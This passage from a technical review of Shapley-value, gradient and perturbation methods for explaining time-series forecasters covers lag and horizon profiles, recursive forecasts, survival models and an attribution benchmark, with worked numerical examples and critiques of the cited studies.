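2. For each group, search the input window for points where the values before and after differ by more than chance would explain. Cut there, and repeat within each piece.
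3. Make each group in each of its segments one player, and estimate the Shapley values by adding the players in random orders. Absent players take the average values of their variables.

This grouping reduced 220 cells to 12 players on average in a model that predicts the next day's return on the S&P 500, and 12,000 cells to 32 in a model that reads ten seconds of a heart's electrical signal. For a stock-market forecast in April 2022, the highest-scoring player was a pair of moving averages over the last seven trading days, which lowered the forecast return by 0.009. The model's typical error was 0.014, so the explanation accounts for the forecast rather than the market's actual movement.

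Kim and Park ran deletion tests on four datasets against five other Shapley methods, and theirs degraded the models most on all four. On electricity-transformer data, the increase in error was 26.5 for GroupSegment-SHAP, 24.4 for the runner-up and 14.9 for TimeSHAP. A further test on the same data took the method apart:

| Variables | Segments | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped | Cut where the data change | 25.9 |
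| Grouped | Equal length | 23.3 |
| Separate | Cut where the data change | 18.2 |
| Separate | Equal length | 20.8 |

Most of the gain came from grouping the variables. Placing window boundaries where the data change worked better than equal-length windows when the variables were grouped, but worse when they were not. This result comes from one dataset, but it fits a general concern. The boundaries depend only on the inputs, and the model may not change how it uses a variable when that variable's behaviour changes.

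GroupSegment-SHAP's running time depends on the length of the series. With each method allowed the same number of model runs, it took 0.47 seconds per forecast on the transformer data, against 0.53 for WindowSHAP and 2.0 for TimeSHAP. On the heart signal, which has 1,000 time steps, it took 2.4 seconds against WindowSHAP's 0.25. This is probably because it has to search every new input for places to cut, which takes longer in a long series.

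### A surrogate with readable inputs

TsSHAP, a method by Raykar and colleagues, trains a second model, called a surrogate, to imitate the forecaster and then explains the surrogate. It first collects the forecaster's predictions for many past dates. It describes each date by inputs that a person can read instead of the raw input table, such as sales three days ago, sales in the same week last year, the highest value of the last three days, the day of the week or whether the date is a holiday. An ensemble of decision trees learns to predict the forecaster's output from these inputs. Because the surrogate is made of trees, the fast algorithm for tree models can compute its SHAP values without sampling coalitions.

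Each input's name then shows which past period it covers. When the forecaster repeated the value from 52 weeks earlier, the input for sales 52 weeks ago dominated the explanation. When it averaged the last six weeks, the six-week mean dominated. These are good checks because the right answer is known, but in both cases the surrogate's candidate inputs happened to include exactly the right one. If a forecaster used a pattern that none of the inputs described, the explanation would attribute its effect to the closest substitutes.

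The explanation's accuracy is also limited by how closely the surrogate imitates the forecaster, and the imitation got worse as the forecasters became more complex. For daily sales of jeans, the surrogate's average error was 2% when it copied a forecaster that repeats the last value, 12% for a six-day average and 16% for simple exponential smoothing, which is still a very simple method. Longer horizons add another complication, because the surrogate forecasts one step at a time and feeds each result back in as an input. For the fifth day ahead, "yesterday's sales" is therefore the surrogate's own forecast for the fourth day, so a high score for it does not identify any observed value as important.

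### Linear models and time-consistent values

SHAP values for classical time-series models can be computed without sampling or a surrogate. In an autoregressive model, the forecast is a weighted sum of past values, so the rule for linear models gives the SHAP value of each lag directly. Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022) write out this calculation in *Feature Importance for Time Series Data* and extend it to models with several series, external inputs and moving-average terms.

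A moving-average model predicts from its own past errors, so to score past values, one must first express the errors in terms of those values. Villani and colleagues replace each error with the change from one value to the next, which is correct only if the earlier forecast was the previous value. For a model with a weight of 0.5 on one past error, repeated substitution to remove the errors gives the value at lag 1 a weight of 0.5 and the value at lag 2 a weight of −0.25. Their replacement gives the value at lag 2 a weight of −0.5 instead. The closed form for purely autoregressive models does not have this problem.

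Their second idea borrows from games that unfold over time, such as agreements between countries to share the cost of cutting pollution. A country may want to leave partway through if the payments it has received do not match what it has contributed. Time-consistent schemes schedule the payments so that at every stage, what a player has received plus the value of staying equals its original share.

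Applied to a forecaster, the features are the players and the input window unfolds from its oldest step to its newest. At each stage, the steps already passed keep their observed values, and the features play for the rest of the window. Write φ(t, i) for the Shapley value of feature i when t steps have passed. The credit for the next step is the drop in that value:

$$\beta(t,i) = \phi(t,i) - \phi(t+1,i)$$

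A feature's score is zero once all steps have passed, so its credits add up to φ(0, i), its ordinary feature-level score. Cell scores are not guaranteed to do this. The game also has far fewer coalitions, W × 2^N instead of 2^(WN) for W time steps and N features. For the weather table, that is about 393,000 instead of 2³³⁶.

In the earlier example, the forecast is x(lag 1) × x(lag 2) × z and all values are 1. With cells as players, each of the three inputs scores 1/3. In the time-consistent version, x starts with a value of 1/2. After lag 2 has passed, the forecast still requires both x and z, so the value of x is still 1/2. Lag 2 therefore gets 0, and lag 1 gets the full 1/2. The two lags play the same role in the formula but get different scores because the method assigns credit in time order. This is reasonable when someone wants to know what remains to be decided as the data come in,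 but misleading as an account of which lags the model uses.

Villani and colleagues compared time-consistent values with ordinary SHAP values for a small recurrent network on household electricity data and found that the two sets differed greatly. The experiment does not show which set is better, because nobody knows which past readings the network relied on.

The same work describes a simpler and more practical way to find events. A reading enters the window at lag 1 and reappears in each later forecast until it drops out. Adding up its SHAP values over all these forecasts gives one score for a calendar moment instead of a lag. In the electricity data, the totals for different meters rose when the appliances on them appeared to switch on. Because the sum keeps the signs, a reading that raised one forecast and lowered the next could have a total near zero.

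### Single cells and forecast error

TempShap, the method of Zhao and colleagues, makes every input cell a player and uses the negative squared error of the forecast as the payoff. Splitting up forecast error is an older idea. Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues (2022) divided a model's error on new data among its predictors, but with each predictor as a single player and therefore without lags. In TempShap there is a separate game for every forecast and forecast step. If y is the true outcome and ŷ(S) the forecast when only the cells in S have their observed values and the others are at their training averages, the payoff is

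$$v(S) = -\bigl(y - \hat{y}(S)\bigr)^2$$

The scores add up to the reduction in squared error that the observed inputs bring compared with an input of averages.

In an invented example with two cells, A and B, the forecast is 4 when both are missing. A raises it by 3 and B by 1.

| Cells present | Forecast | Squared error if the outcome is 10 | Squared error if the outcome is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
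| None | 4 | 36 | 1 |
| A | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| B | 5 | 25 | 4 |
| A and B | 8 | 4 | 25 |

Suppose the outcome is 10. If A is added first, it cuts the squared error by 27, and B then cuts it by 5. If B is added first, it cuts the error by 11, and A then cuts it by 21. The averages are 24 for A and 8 for B. If the outcome is 3 instead, the same inputs and forecast give averages of −18 for A and −6 for B, because both cells moved the forecast away from the outcome.

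TempShap therefore explains a forecast's error after the fact. It cannot explain why tomorrow's forecast is high, since the outcome is not yet available. A flood warning needs an explanation before the river rises, so the payoff has to be the forecast itself. A would then score 3 and B would score 1, whatever happens later. The error version is for reviewing past performance, for example to see which inputs repeatedly increased a model's error.

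For a linear forecaster, the error score equals the prediction score times the sum of the errors with all inputs missing and with all inputs present. When the outcome is 10, these errors are 6 and 2, so A's prediction score of 3 becomes an error score of 8 × 3 = 24. Within a single forecast step, both scores therefore distribute credit over the lags in the same proportions. Zhao and colleagues found that switching scores also made little difference for neural forecasters, moving the average lag by at most 0.3.

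To estimate the scores, TempShap starts with every cell missing, restores the cells one at a time in a random order, and records how much each restoration changes the squared error. It then does the same in the reverse order and averages the two results. It repeats this for several pairs of orders.

Using each order together with its reverse removes the noise from interactions between two cells. When two cells interact, the one that joins later gets the credit for the interaction. Reversing the order swaps which cell joins later, so averaging the two orders gives each cell half the credit. Only interactions between three or more cells still cause noise. The squared error of a linear forecaster has no such interactions, so one pair of orders gives the exact Shapley values, as in the example with A and B.

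Each order requires one model run per cell plus one for the empty input, and each run returns all forecast steps. The weather table therefore needs 337 runs per order, or about 21,600 per forecast with 32 pairs of orders, the setting for Zhao and colleagues' profiles. With the same number of pairs, the 3,285 weather cells of the large river model would need about 210,000 runs per forecast, compared with the SHAP library's default of 8,618 coalitions. TempShap has not been tried at that scale; its experiments used windows of 24 steps and at most 14 features.

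To summarise the timing, TempShap averages the absolute scores over forecasts and forecast steps. This gives a lag profile for each feature, and the profile's centre is the average lag weighted by importance:

$$g_i(\ell) = \frac{1}{NH}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\bigl|\phi_{n,h}(i,\ell)\bigr|, \qquad \bar{\ell}_i = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, g_i(\ell)}{\sum_\ell g_i(\ell)}$$

Averaging over lags instead gives a profile over the forecast steps. Like a SHAP ranking, the lag profile uses absolute values, so it does not separate helpful lags from harmful ones.

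### Finding planted lags

Nobody knows the true lag profile of a neural network trained on real data, so Zhao and colleagues trained a recurrent network on artificial data in which the outcome depended on known cells. The input had 24 steps and eight features. The outcome was the average of feature 0 over three steps, plus the average of feature 4 over three other steps, plus noise. The two signals were centred at positions 9 and 17, counting from 0 at the oldest step, which correspond to lags 15 and 7.

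| Method | One player is | Centre for feature 0 (true value 9) | Centre for feature 4 (true value 17) | Model runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-level Shapley values | A feature | none | none | 5,900 | 1.3 s |
| WindowSHAP | A window | none | none | 25,000 | 0.2 s |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | A group in a segment | 13.0 | 11.5 | 800 | 64.2 s |
| Graph-based cell method | A cell | 9.7 | 16.3 | 706,000 | 23.6 s |
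| TempShap | A cell | 9.4 | 16.4 | 111,000 | 0.5 s |

The feature-level method correctly ranked features 0 and 4 highest but gave no lags. The version of WindowSHAP tested grouped all features in a window together, so it could not score either feature separately. Only methods that score individual cells came close to both positions. PAX-TS, a non-Shapley method that perturbs one cell at a time, estimated the positions as 9.4 and 15.2 and took 0.7 seconds.

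TempShap's two estimates are both shifted slightly towards 11.5, the middle of the window. Small non-zero scores in every cell without a signal would cause this. A shift of this size would occur if between a tenth and a sixth of each feature's total score were spread evenly over the window. In that case, the profile's peak is a better guide to the true lag than its centre.

GroupSegment-SHAP placed feature 4 exactly in the middle, as a flat profile would, and placed feature 0 later than feature 4 when it is actually earlier. Much of this is due to the test data. Each step was drawn independently from the same distribution, so the inputs had no changes that the method could use to divide the sequence into segments. Only the outcome's dependence on the inputs varied over time.

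Kim and Park got the opposite result in a synthetic test where the planted signals filled whole blocks, each a group of variables over a segment of time. GroupSegment-SHAP's overlap with the planted cells was 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The next best method reached 0.32, and TimeSHAP and WindowSHAP reached about 0.08. Kim and Park acknowledge that the design may favour their method. In both studies, the method whose players had the same shape as the planted signal did best, so neither result shows which players to choose for a model whose use of the past is unknown.

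TempShap made about 140 times as many model runs as GroupSegment-SHAP in less than a hundredth of the time, because a graphics card handles small networks in large batches and GroupSegment-SHAP spent most of its time finding groups. The number of runs implies that the test covered about 96 forecasts, so GroupSegment-SHAP took roughly 0.7 seconds per forecast, close to the times that Kim and Park report. With a large forecaster, each model run would take longer, and GroupSegment-SHAP could be the faster method.

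Two other checks show that TempShap's sampling works. On a table of 12 cells, small enough to go through all 4,096 coalitions, its estimated centre matched the exact one at 2.54, where the planted value was 2.5. For linear forecasters trained on real data, its scores agreed with the formula for linear models. The planted signals test the harder question of whether the scores find the cells that matter, but only in data whose time steps were independent. Time steps in real series are seldom independent, and neighbouring values that carry the same information make the cells that matter harder to find.

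### Lag profiles on real data

Zhao and colleagues then computed lag profiles for three real datasets: the weather table, measurements from an electricity transformer, and daily exchange rates. They trained a recurrent network (an LSTM), a transformer and a linear model called DLinear on each dataset. The table gives the centre of each profile as a lag. A flat profile over 24 steps has its centre at 12.5.

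| Data | LSTM | Transformer | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 11.5 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| Electricity transformer | 11.4 | 11.0 | 11.8 |
| Exchange rates | 9.7 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Most of the profiles were close to flat, with no consistent tendency for recent values to dominate or for recurrent networks to rely on them more than transformers did. The LSTM's profile had the most recent centre for the weather and exchange-rate data, and the transformer's did for the electricity data. Most of the differences between centres are smaller than one and a half time steps, and each architecture has only one trained model per dataset, so another training run might change the order.

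Sampling noise probably did not cause the flatness. With 32 pairs of orders, repeated estimates of the most important feature's profile were nearly identical in eight of the nine cases. In the ninth, the transformer for exchange rates, the estimates varied enough to leave the profile's detailed shape uncertain.

The LSTM for exchange rates is the only model in the table that relies markedly more on recent values, and that finding depends on how the method fills in missing cells. When Zhao and colleagues filled them with values that were plausible given the remaining cells, instead of averages, the centre moved from a lag of 9.7 to about 12.7. In the other eight cases, it moved by one step or less.

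A profile with a centre near 12.5 may be flat or may have separate peaks. An hourly model that used only the latest value and the value from the same time yesterday, with equal weight, would have peaks at lags 1 and 24 and a centre of exactly 12.5. The full profile would show both peaks.

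## How an input's influence changes over the forecast

A horizon profile shows a feature's importance at each forecast step. Unlike a lag profile, it can distinguish a feature that drives tomorrow's forecast from one that drives next week's. To interpret it, an analyst needs to know whether the model predicts all steps at once or builds each step on the one before.

### One explanation per forecast step

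Analysts usually compute SHAP values separately for each forecast step. In *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) prove that computing the ordinary Shapley value separately for each output is the only rule that satisfies all four Shapley axioms. They treat a coalition's payoff as a list of numbers, one per output, and apply the axioms to the whole list. Efficiency, for example, requires the players' lists to add up to the full list of payoffs.

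The dummy, symmetry, efficiency and linearity axioms prevent credit from passing from one forecast day to another. Suppose a group of players earns a payoff only if all of them are present. Players outside the group get nothing (dummy), those inside get equal shares (symmetry), and the shares add up to the payoff (efficiency). If the payoff is only for the day 3 forecast, so is every share. Any game is a weighted sum of such games, so by linearity the same holds for every game.

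A method that mixes outputs therefore has to break an axiom. Biccari and colleagues accept that this can be reasonable, for example when some outputs matter more than others. Explaining a river's total discharge over a week does not require such a method, because the total is a single output and, by linearity, its SHAP values are the sums of the daily ones.

Shapley values for the week's peak generally cannot be found by adding or averaging the daily scores. Suppose rain contributes 4 to the forecast for day 1, snowmelt contributes 3 to the forecast for day 2, and nothing else contributes to either, so the peak is 4. Rain raises the peak by 4 if it is added first and by 1 if it is added after snowmelt, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.5, and snowmelt gets the remaining 1.5. A flood manager who wants to explain the peak therefore has to use the peak itself as the payoff.

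Each run of a multi-output model returns every forecast step, so the same runs can be used to explain each step separately. The R package *shapr* (2025) also has a function for forecasts that models the distribution of the missing inputs once and reuses it for all steps, which avoids repeating the most computationally intensive part of the calculation.

### Forecasts that build on earlier forecasts

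Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Horizon Forecasting*, distinguish three established ways to forecast many steps.

| Strategy | Where the forecast for step 8 comes from |
|---|---|
| Direct | A model trained only to predict step 8 |
| Multi-step | The eighth output of one model that predicts all steps together |
| Recursive | The eighth pass of a one-step model, which reads its own earlier predictions as inputs |

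In a direct forecaster, some differences between steps come from fitting each model separately. When Wolff and colleagues simulated a linear process, separate models had higher estimation variance than one model with shared parameters, meaning their forecasts depended more on the particular training sample. A direct forecaster's horizon profile can jump between neighbouring steps for the same reason.

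Wolff and colleagues propose a fourth strategy, in which the forecast is a smooth function of the step:

$$\hat{y}(h) = \sum_k \theta_k(\text{past})\,\phi_k(h)$$

The past data affect only the weights θ, because the functions φ depend only on the step. Since SHAP values are linear, an input's SHAP value at any step is the sum of its SHAP values for the weights, each multiplied by the corresponding function's value at that step. Explaining each weight once would therefore give the SHAP values for a horizon of any length.

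Recursive forecasters are harder to explain. Take an invented model of the water level in a leaking tank:

y(next) = 0.8y + 0.5c

The tank keeps 80% of its level y from one day to the next, and each unit of planned inflow c adds 0.5. The level is 10 now, the inflow is 1 on every future day, and the baseline for both inputs is 0. Applying the model h times gives a forecast of 10 × 0.8^h from the starting level plus 2.5 × (1 − 0.8^h) from the inflow. The two parts do not interact, so they are the SHAP values of y and c when all future inflow is treated as a single player.

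| Step | Starting level y | Inflow c | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 0.50 | 8.50 |
| 2 | 6.40 | 0.90 | 7.30 |
| 4 | 4.10 | 1.48 | 5.57 |
| 7 | 2.10 | 1.98 | 4.07 |
| 8 | 1.68 | 2.08 | 3.76 |
| Average of steps 1–8 | 4.16 | 1.46 | 5.62 |

The starting level has the most influence through step 7, and the inflow has the most from step 8 onwards. But averaged over eight steps, the starting level's score is almost three times the inflow's. Someone using that average to decide how much water to let in next week would underestimate the inflow's influence.

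These scores trace every forecast back to the original inputs. Explaining only the model's last pass understates the influence of inflow. The inputs to that pass are the predicted level for day 7, which is 4.07, and the inflow on day 8, and they contribute 3.26 and 0.5 to the forecast. However, 1.58 of the 3.26 comes from inflow on the first seven days, which the model has already included in the predicted level.

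*ML-IAM v1.0* (2026) gives a one-step explanation of this kind. The study trains machine learning models to imitate integrated assessment models, which are large simulations that link the economy, energy use and the climate. It computes SHAP values for one of the trained models, a tree-based model, with the lagged inputs set to the values that the original simulations reported, so a lagged input's score covers its effect on a single step. This is the right calculation for checking how the model uses accurate recent data, but it does not show which starting conditions or policies drive the end of a long projection, where the lagged inputs are the model's own predictions.

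The alternative is to explain the whole chain of predictions. Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026), in *GeoXplain*, do this for Aurora, a weather model that can feed each forecast back in to predict the next. They explain a forecast of humidity over Zurich in July 2024 with Integrated Gradients, a method based on the model's derivatives, and trace each later step back to the original weather map. For the first forecast, the important areas included one southeast of Zurich and one near Lyon. At longer lead times these faded, and stronger scores appeared over western France and northern Spain. The wind was blowing from there towards Zurich, so the change fits humid air having further to travel. This is a single case, chosen to demonstrate a visualisation tool, and the match with the wind does not prove that the model represents the movement of air.

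In the tank model, the starting level's influence fades because its coefficient is below 1. With a coefficient of 1.1, its contribution would grow from 11 at step 1 to 21.4 at step 8. In a nonlinear model the effective coefficient changes from step to step, so influence can grow over some steps and shrink over others.

Recursive forecasting can also magnify estimation errors. Green, Day and Abdallah (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, show that the estimation variance of a recursive forecast equals the one-step model's estimation variance times an amplification factor, which reflects how strongly repeated passes magnify small differences in the model's parameters. When that factor is large, retraining the same forecaster could change the late part of a horizon profile much more than the early part.

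### Horizon profiles and rank settling

TempShap, the method of Zhao and colleagues that scores every input cell by its effect on squared error, computes a horizon profile by averaging absolute scores over forecasts and lags:

$$D_i(h) = \frac{1}{NL}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\bigl|\phi_{n,h}(i,\ell)\bigr|$$

Here N is the number of forecasts and L is the number of lags. Zhao and colleagues tested it on artificial data in which one feature's effect shrank by 15% with each forecast step, and the profile followed that decline. In a second test, four features of different strengths all faded at the same rate. Their scores fell over the horizon, and their ranking stayed the same from the first step.

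To measure changes in the order, Zhao and colleagues define a settling step. They rank the features by their total importance up to step h and compare this ranking with the one for the full horizon, using a rank correlation called Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders. The ranking has settled at the first step from which tau stays at 0.9 or above. The results for their 24-step forecasts were:

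| Data | LSTM | Transformer | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jena weather | 16 | 17 | 2 |
| Electricity transformer | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Exchange rates | 1 | 4 | 4 |

On the weather data, the two neural networks' feature rankings kept changing until two thirds of the way through the horizon, while the linear model's ranking was nearly final after two hours. Each of these results, like the lag profiles, comes from a single training run. The weather table also contains several closely related variables, such as temperature and potential temperature, that can easily swap places because they carry nearly the same information. This may partly explain why the networks' rankings settled late.

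The settling step can also be misleading because it uses cumulative importance. In the tank example, the starting level has the higher cumulative score at every step up to 8, so the ranking of an eight-day forecast settles at step 1, even though the inflow has the higher daily score on day 8. If the forecast runs for 24 days, the inflow's cumulative score overtakes that of the starting level on day 20. The ranking then settles at step 20, twelve days after the inflow took the lead in the daily scores. The settling step therefore does not reliably show whether or when the daily leader changes, but the horizon profiles show both.

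On real data, the influence of the top feature in Zhao and colleagues' forecasters fluctuated over the horizon instead of falling steadily. Sampling noise is an unlikely cause, since repeated estimates gave almost the same horizon profile in all nine combinations of data and model.

A feature's horizon profile could vary because of the payoff used to compute it. TempShap scores depend on the size of the forecast's errors, which usually changes with the step. Suppose a feature moves the forecast 2 units closer to the outcome at two different steps. At the first step, it reduces the error from 3 to 1, so the squared error falls by 8. At the later step, it reduces the error from 5 to 3, so the squared error falls by 16. The feature's score doubles even though its effect on the forecast is the same. An analyst who wants to know how the forecast uses its inputs should therefore use the forecast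 itself as the payoff.

When attributions explain the forecast itself, their sign also matters. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* explains hourly forecasts of electricity demand in part of Germany for the coming week, or 168 steps. In one December forecast, cold weather early in the week raised the predicted demand, and milder weather in the last two days lowered it. The past week's demand raised the weekday predictions in that forecast, but in another from later in December it lowered the predictions for days 3 to 7. Averaging absolute values would show temperature and past demand as important throughout and hide these changes of sign.

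Some influences in these forecasts were also periodic. The hour of the day lowered predictions every night and produced two peaks each day. In a model with strong daily cycles, an input can have as much influence at hour 160 as at hour 16.

### Wind power: from recent output to site identity

A decline in influence over the forecast horizon is more plausible for inputs that describe the current state, such as a wind farm's latest output. Southam, Fan and Li (2026), in *Multistep and Multivariate Time Series Explainability with GradientSHAP*, studied a recurrent network that compresses 48 hours of data and then predicts wind power hour by hour for the next 24 hours. They trained it on 2008–2010 data from sites in Washington, New York, Iowa and Texas, and tested it on 2012 data. They explained 300 test windows with GradientSHAP, which estimates SHAP values from the model's gradients, and scored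 every input for every forecast hour.

The most recent power reading, at lag 1, dominated the first seven forecast hours and mattered little afterwards. The most important input then became the site's identity, a label for the location, with a smaller contribution from the month. This resembles the tank example, in which the influence of the starting level fades and a steady input takes over. Current wind is a good predictor of wind an hour ahead, but for tomorrow's wind the best available information may be how windy the site usually is at that time of year.

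The evidence that recent power's influence fades is better than the evidence that the site dominates, because the scores for recent power do not depend on the workaround needed to score the site. The model looks up each site's number in a table of learned values, and GradientSHAP could not score that number directly because a whole number has no gradient. Southam and colleagues instead summed the gradients of the learned values. GradientSHAP then multiplies an input's gradient by the difference between its value and a baseline value. If that difference is between two site numbers, the score depends on the arbitrary order in which the sites were numbered. Sites 0 and 10 had the highest scores, and sites 4, 5 and 6 had the lowest. Either the numbering or real differences between the sites could produce this pattern. Renumbering the sites and repeating the analysis would show whether the numbering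 is responsible.

Southam and colleagues also looked at one forecast with a peak in production, during which the site became more important and recent power less so. The hour at which recent data stop mattering therefore probably varies with the weather. An average over 300 windows gives a typical value, so a grid operator who needs to know how long the latest reading will remain useful today would have to look at the explanation of today's forecast.

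### Separate models for separate lead times

Another way to study lead time is to train one model per horizon and compare how the models rank the inputs. In *Explainable machine learning for predicting ICU mortality in myocardial infarction patients*, Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025) trained separate tree-based models to predict death 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours in advance. They used data from 26,218 heart attack patients in American intensive care units, 12% of whom died there. Each model uses the average and standard deviation of every measurement from admission to the cut-off, so the 6-hour model has 18 more hours of data than the 24-hour model. AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, rose from 0.882 at 24 hours to 0.920 at 6 hours.

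The SHAP rankings differed between the models. Closer to death, ventilator use ranked lower relative to blood measurements such as high lactate and low albumin, and glucose became more important. Mesinovic and colleagues conclude that doctors should watch different signs at different stages.

The comparison does show which inputs each model relies on. For a direct forecaster, which consists of separate models, that is a complete explanation of the system in use. It can also help a hospital choose measurements for a dedicated 24-hour warning. But several things change between the four models at once, and any of them could alter the ranking:

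- The patients: someone who dies ten hours after admission can appear in the data for the 6-hour model but not in the data for the other three.
- The inputs: an average over a longer stay is a different quantity, even under the same name.
- The training: each model has its own settings and its own random variation. Two correlated measurements, such as lactate and bicarbonate, can swap ranks because one model happened to split on the first and another on the second.

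Mesinovic and colleagues checked their rankings by adding random noise variables, and the top features stayed the same. This suggests that the top rankings are robust to irrelevant inputs, but it does not measure how much the ranking would change if they retrained the same model for the same lead time. A stricter test would keep only patients who appear in all four datasets, train each model several times on resampled data, and check whether the rankings differ more between lead times than between repeats. Running the 6-hour model on the 24-hour inputs would also help separate changes in the model from changes in the data.

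The rankings are also limited in practice because they are defined by the time remaining before death. Clinicians don't know whether a patient is 6 or 24 hours from dying, so they don't know which ranking applies. The rankings don't show how an input's influence varies by lag, either. Lactate may matter in the 6-hour model because it jumped recently or because it has been high since admission, and the average does not separate the two.

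Explaining a single model repeatedly avoids the differences that come from training separate models. In *DynSurvX*, Nguyen and Guilloux (2026) recompute the explanation of one survival model, which predicts how long a patient will live, each time new measurements arrive. They first score each measurement's whole history as one unit and then divide only the important histories into shorter intervals, which cut computing time by 41–80% compared with a window-based method. In simulations, the scores matched the inputs' theoretical importance more closely when the model predicted better. The method shows how the explanation changes with the date of the prediction, not with the lead time.

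*SurvSHAP(t)* (Krzyziński, 2022) is a closer equivalent for lead time. A survival model can predict a patient's probability of being alive at each future time, and SurvSHAP(t) computes a Shapley value for every input at each of those times. The patient, the inputs and the model stay fixed, and only the forecast time varies. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) notes that the Shapley axioms hold at each time point, so a patient's scores at 6 hours add up to the difference between that patient's predicted 6-hour survival probability and the average prediction, and likewise at 24 hours.

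Even these scores need careful reading, because a survival curve is cumulative. A condition that raises the risk of death only during the first six hours also lowers the probability of being alive at 24 hours, so its score at 24 hours can be large even though it has no effect on anyone who survives the first six. To find out when the condition raises the risk, an analyst would explain the probability of dying within each interval, given survival up to its start.

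## Gradient, masking and perturbation methods that locate importance in time

Scoring every input cell with Shapley values takes many model runs, about 210,000 per forecast for the weather cells of the large river model. Neural networks allow an approach that needs less computation. One backward pass, the same calculation used in training, gives the gradient for all input cells at once. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each cell changes. The result is an attribution map, a table with one score per feature and lag, which much of the literature calls a saliency map. Other methods fill in the same table by hiding parts of the input and recording how the output changes.

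### Integrated Gradients

A raw gradient can miss an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. If x is 2 and the baseline is 0, x has raised the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient is 0 because the curve is flat at 2.

Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline x′ to the actual input x, then multiplies by the distance travelled. For feature i at lag ℓ, the score is

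$$\mathrm{IG}(i,\ell) = \bigl(x_{i,\ell} - x'_{i,\ell}\bigr)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_{i,\ell}}\,d\alpha$$

In the turbine example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full rise in output. The score must equal this rise because Integrated Gradients also satisfies the efficiency axiom, here called completeness, which requires the scores to add up to f(x) − f(x′). In practice, a computer can only add up gradients at a limited number of points on the path, so if the scores miss this total, it needs more points.

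Integrated Gradients often agrees with the Shapley value. For the four-cell river model with its interaction between new rain and wet ground, it gives 3.72 to rain at lag 1 and 2.72 to rain at lag 3, the same as SHAP. The two methods differ for a function such as min(x₁, x₂). With a baseline of 0 and inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input along the whole path, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

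"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends 20 to 300 gradient calculations per explanation. Each of RiverFormer's eight forecast steps needs its own explanation, which makes 160 to 2,400 calculations in total. Each calculation takes longer than an ordinary model run, but the total still requires much less computation than cell-by-cell Shapley sampling.

### Expected gradients and GradientSHAP

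Like SHAP, Integrated Gradients depends on the baseline. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, avoid relying on a single baseline by averaging over many examples from the training data. A full path calculation for each example would be slow, so their method, expected gradients, draws a random example x′ and a random point α on the path together, and averages over the draws:

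$$\mathrm{EG}(i,\ell) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[\bigl(x_{i,\ell} - x'_{i,\ell}\bigr)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_{i,\ell}}\right]$$

The scores now add up to the difference between this forecast and the average forecast over the examples. In tests on synthetic tables with correlated features, expected gradients beat Integrated Gradients on 17 of 18 measures, mostly by less than 5%.

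GradientSHAP, which Southam and colleagues used to explain their wind-power forecasts, is nearly the same calculation but adds random noise to the input first. *Attribution algorithms*, part of the documentation for the widely used Captum library, states that the results approximate SHAP values if the features are independent and the explanation model is linear between input and baseline. Hourly temperatures are far from independent and neural networks are not linear, so in forecasting the results may differ from SHAP values despite the method's name. The gradient explainer in SHAP's own library uses expected gradients, which its documentation also describes as an approximation.

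### The benchmark of 2020

Researchers developed most of these methods on images and text. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tested whether the methods also work on time series. They filled tables of 50 features by 50 time steps with noise, then marked certain cells as informative by adding 1 to them in one class of examples and subtracting 1 in the other. Combining ten layouts of informative cells, such as a box in the middle, a box that moves or a few features over most of the period, with seven kinds of noise gave 70 datasets. They trained four types of network to tell the classes apart: a recurrent network (LSTM), an LSTM with attention, a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides filters along the time axis, and a transformer. The benchmark covered ten explanation methods, including raw gradients,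 Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, occlusion and sampled Shapley values, and reported results only for networks that classified more than 95% of cases correctly.

The methods often found the right time step but then marked almost every feature in it as important, whether or not it was informative. The type of network affected the quality of the attribution maps more than the choice of method did. For the LSTM, masking the highest-scoring inputs reduced accuracy about as much as masking random ones.

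Two further experiments narrowed down the cause. When a convolutional network treated the same table as an image, its maps highlighted the informative cells, but the TCN's maps did not. The TCN's maps also became clear when Ismail and colleagues reshaped the table into one long series. The methods therefore failed when the network had to handle time and features as separate dimensions. Ismail and colleagues left the mathematical reason as an open question.

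Some of the measured failure may be correct behaviour. The informative cells in the larger boxes made up more than 35% of the table, or at least 875 cells, and each carried the same signal. If the noise was independent, a classifier that averaged only ten of them would be right in about 99.9% of cases. A network could ignore the rest, and a faithful map would then leave them blank. This could explain why some informative cells scored low, but not why some uninformative cells scored high.

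Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, works on top of any existing method:

1. Hide all features at one time step, recompute the attribution map, and add up how much the scores change. The total is the step's time relevance.
2. For each step whose time relevance exceeds a threshold, hide one feature at a time and again add up the changes. This gives the feature relevance.
3. Multiply the two numbers to get the cell's score.

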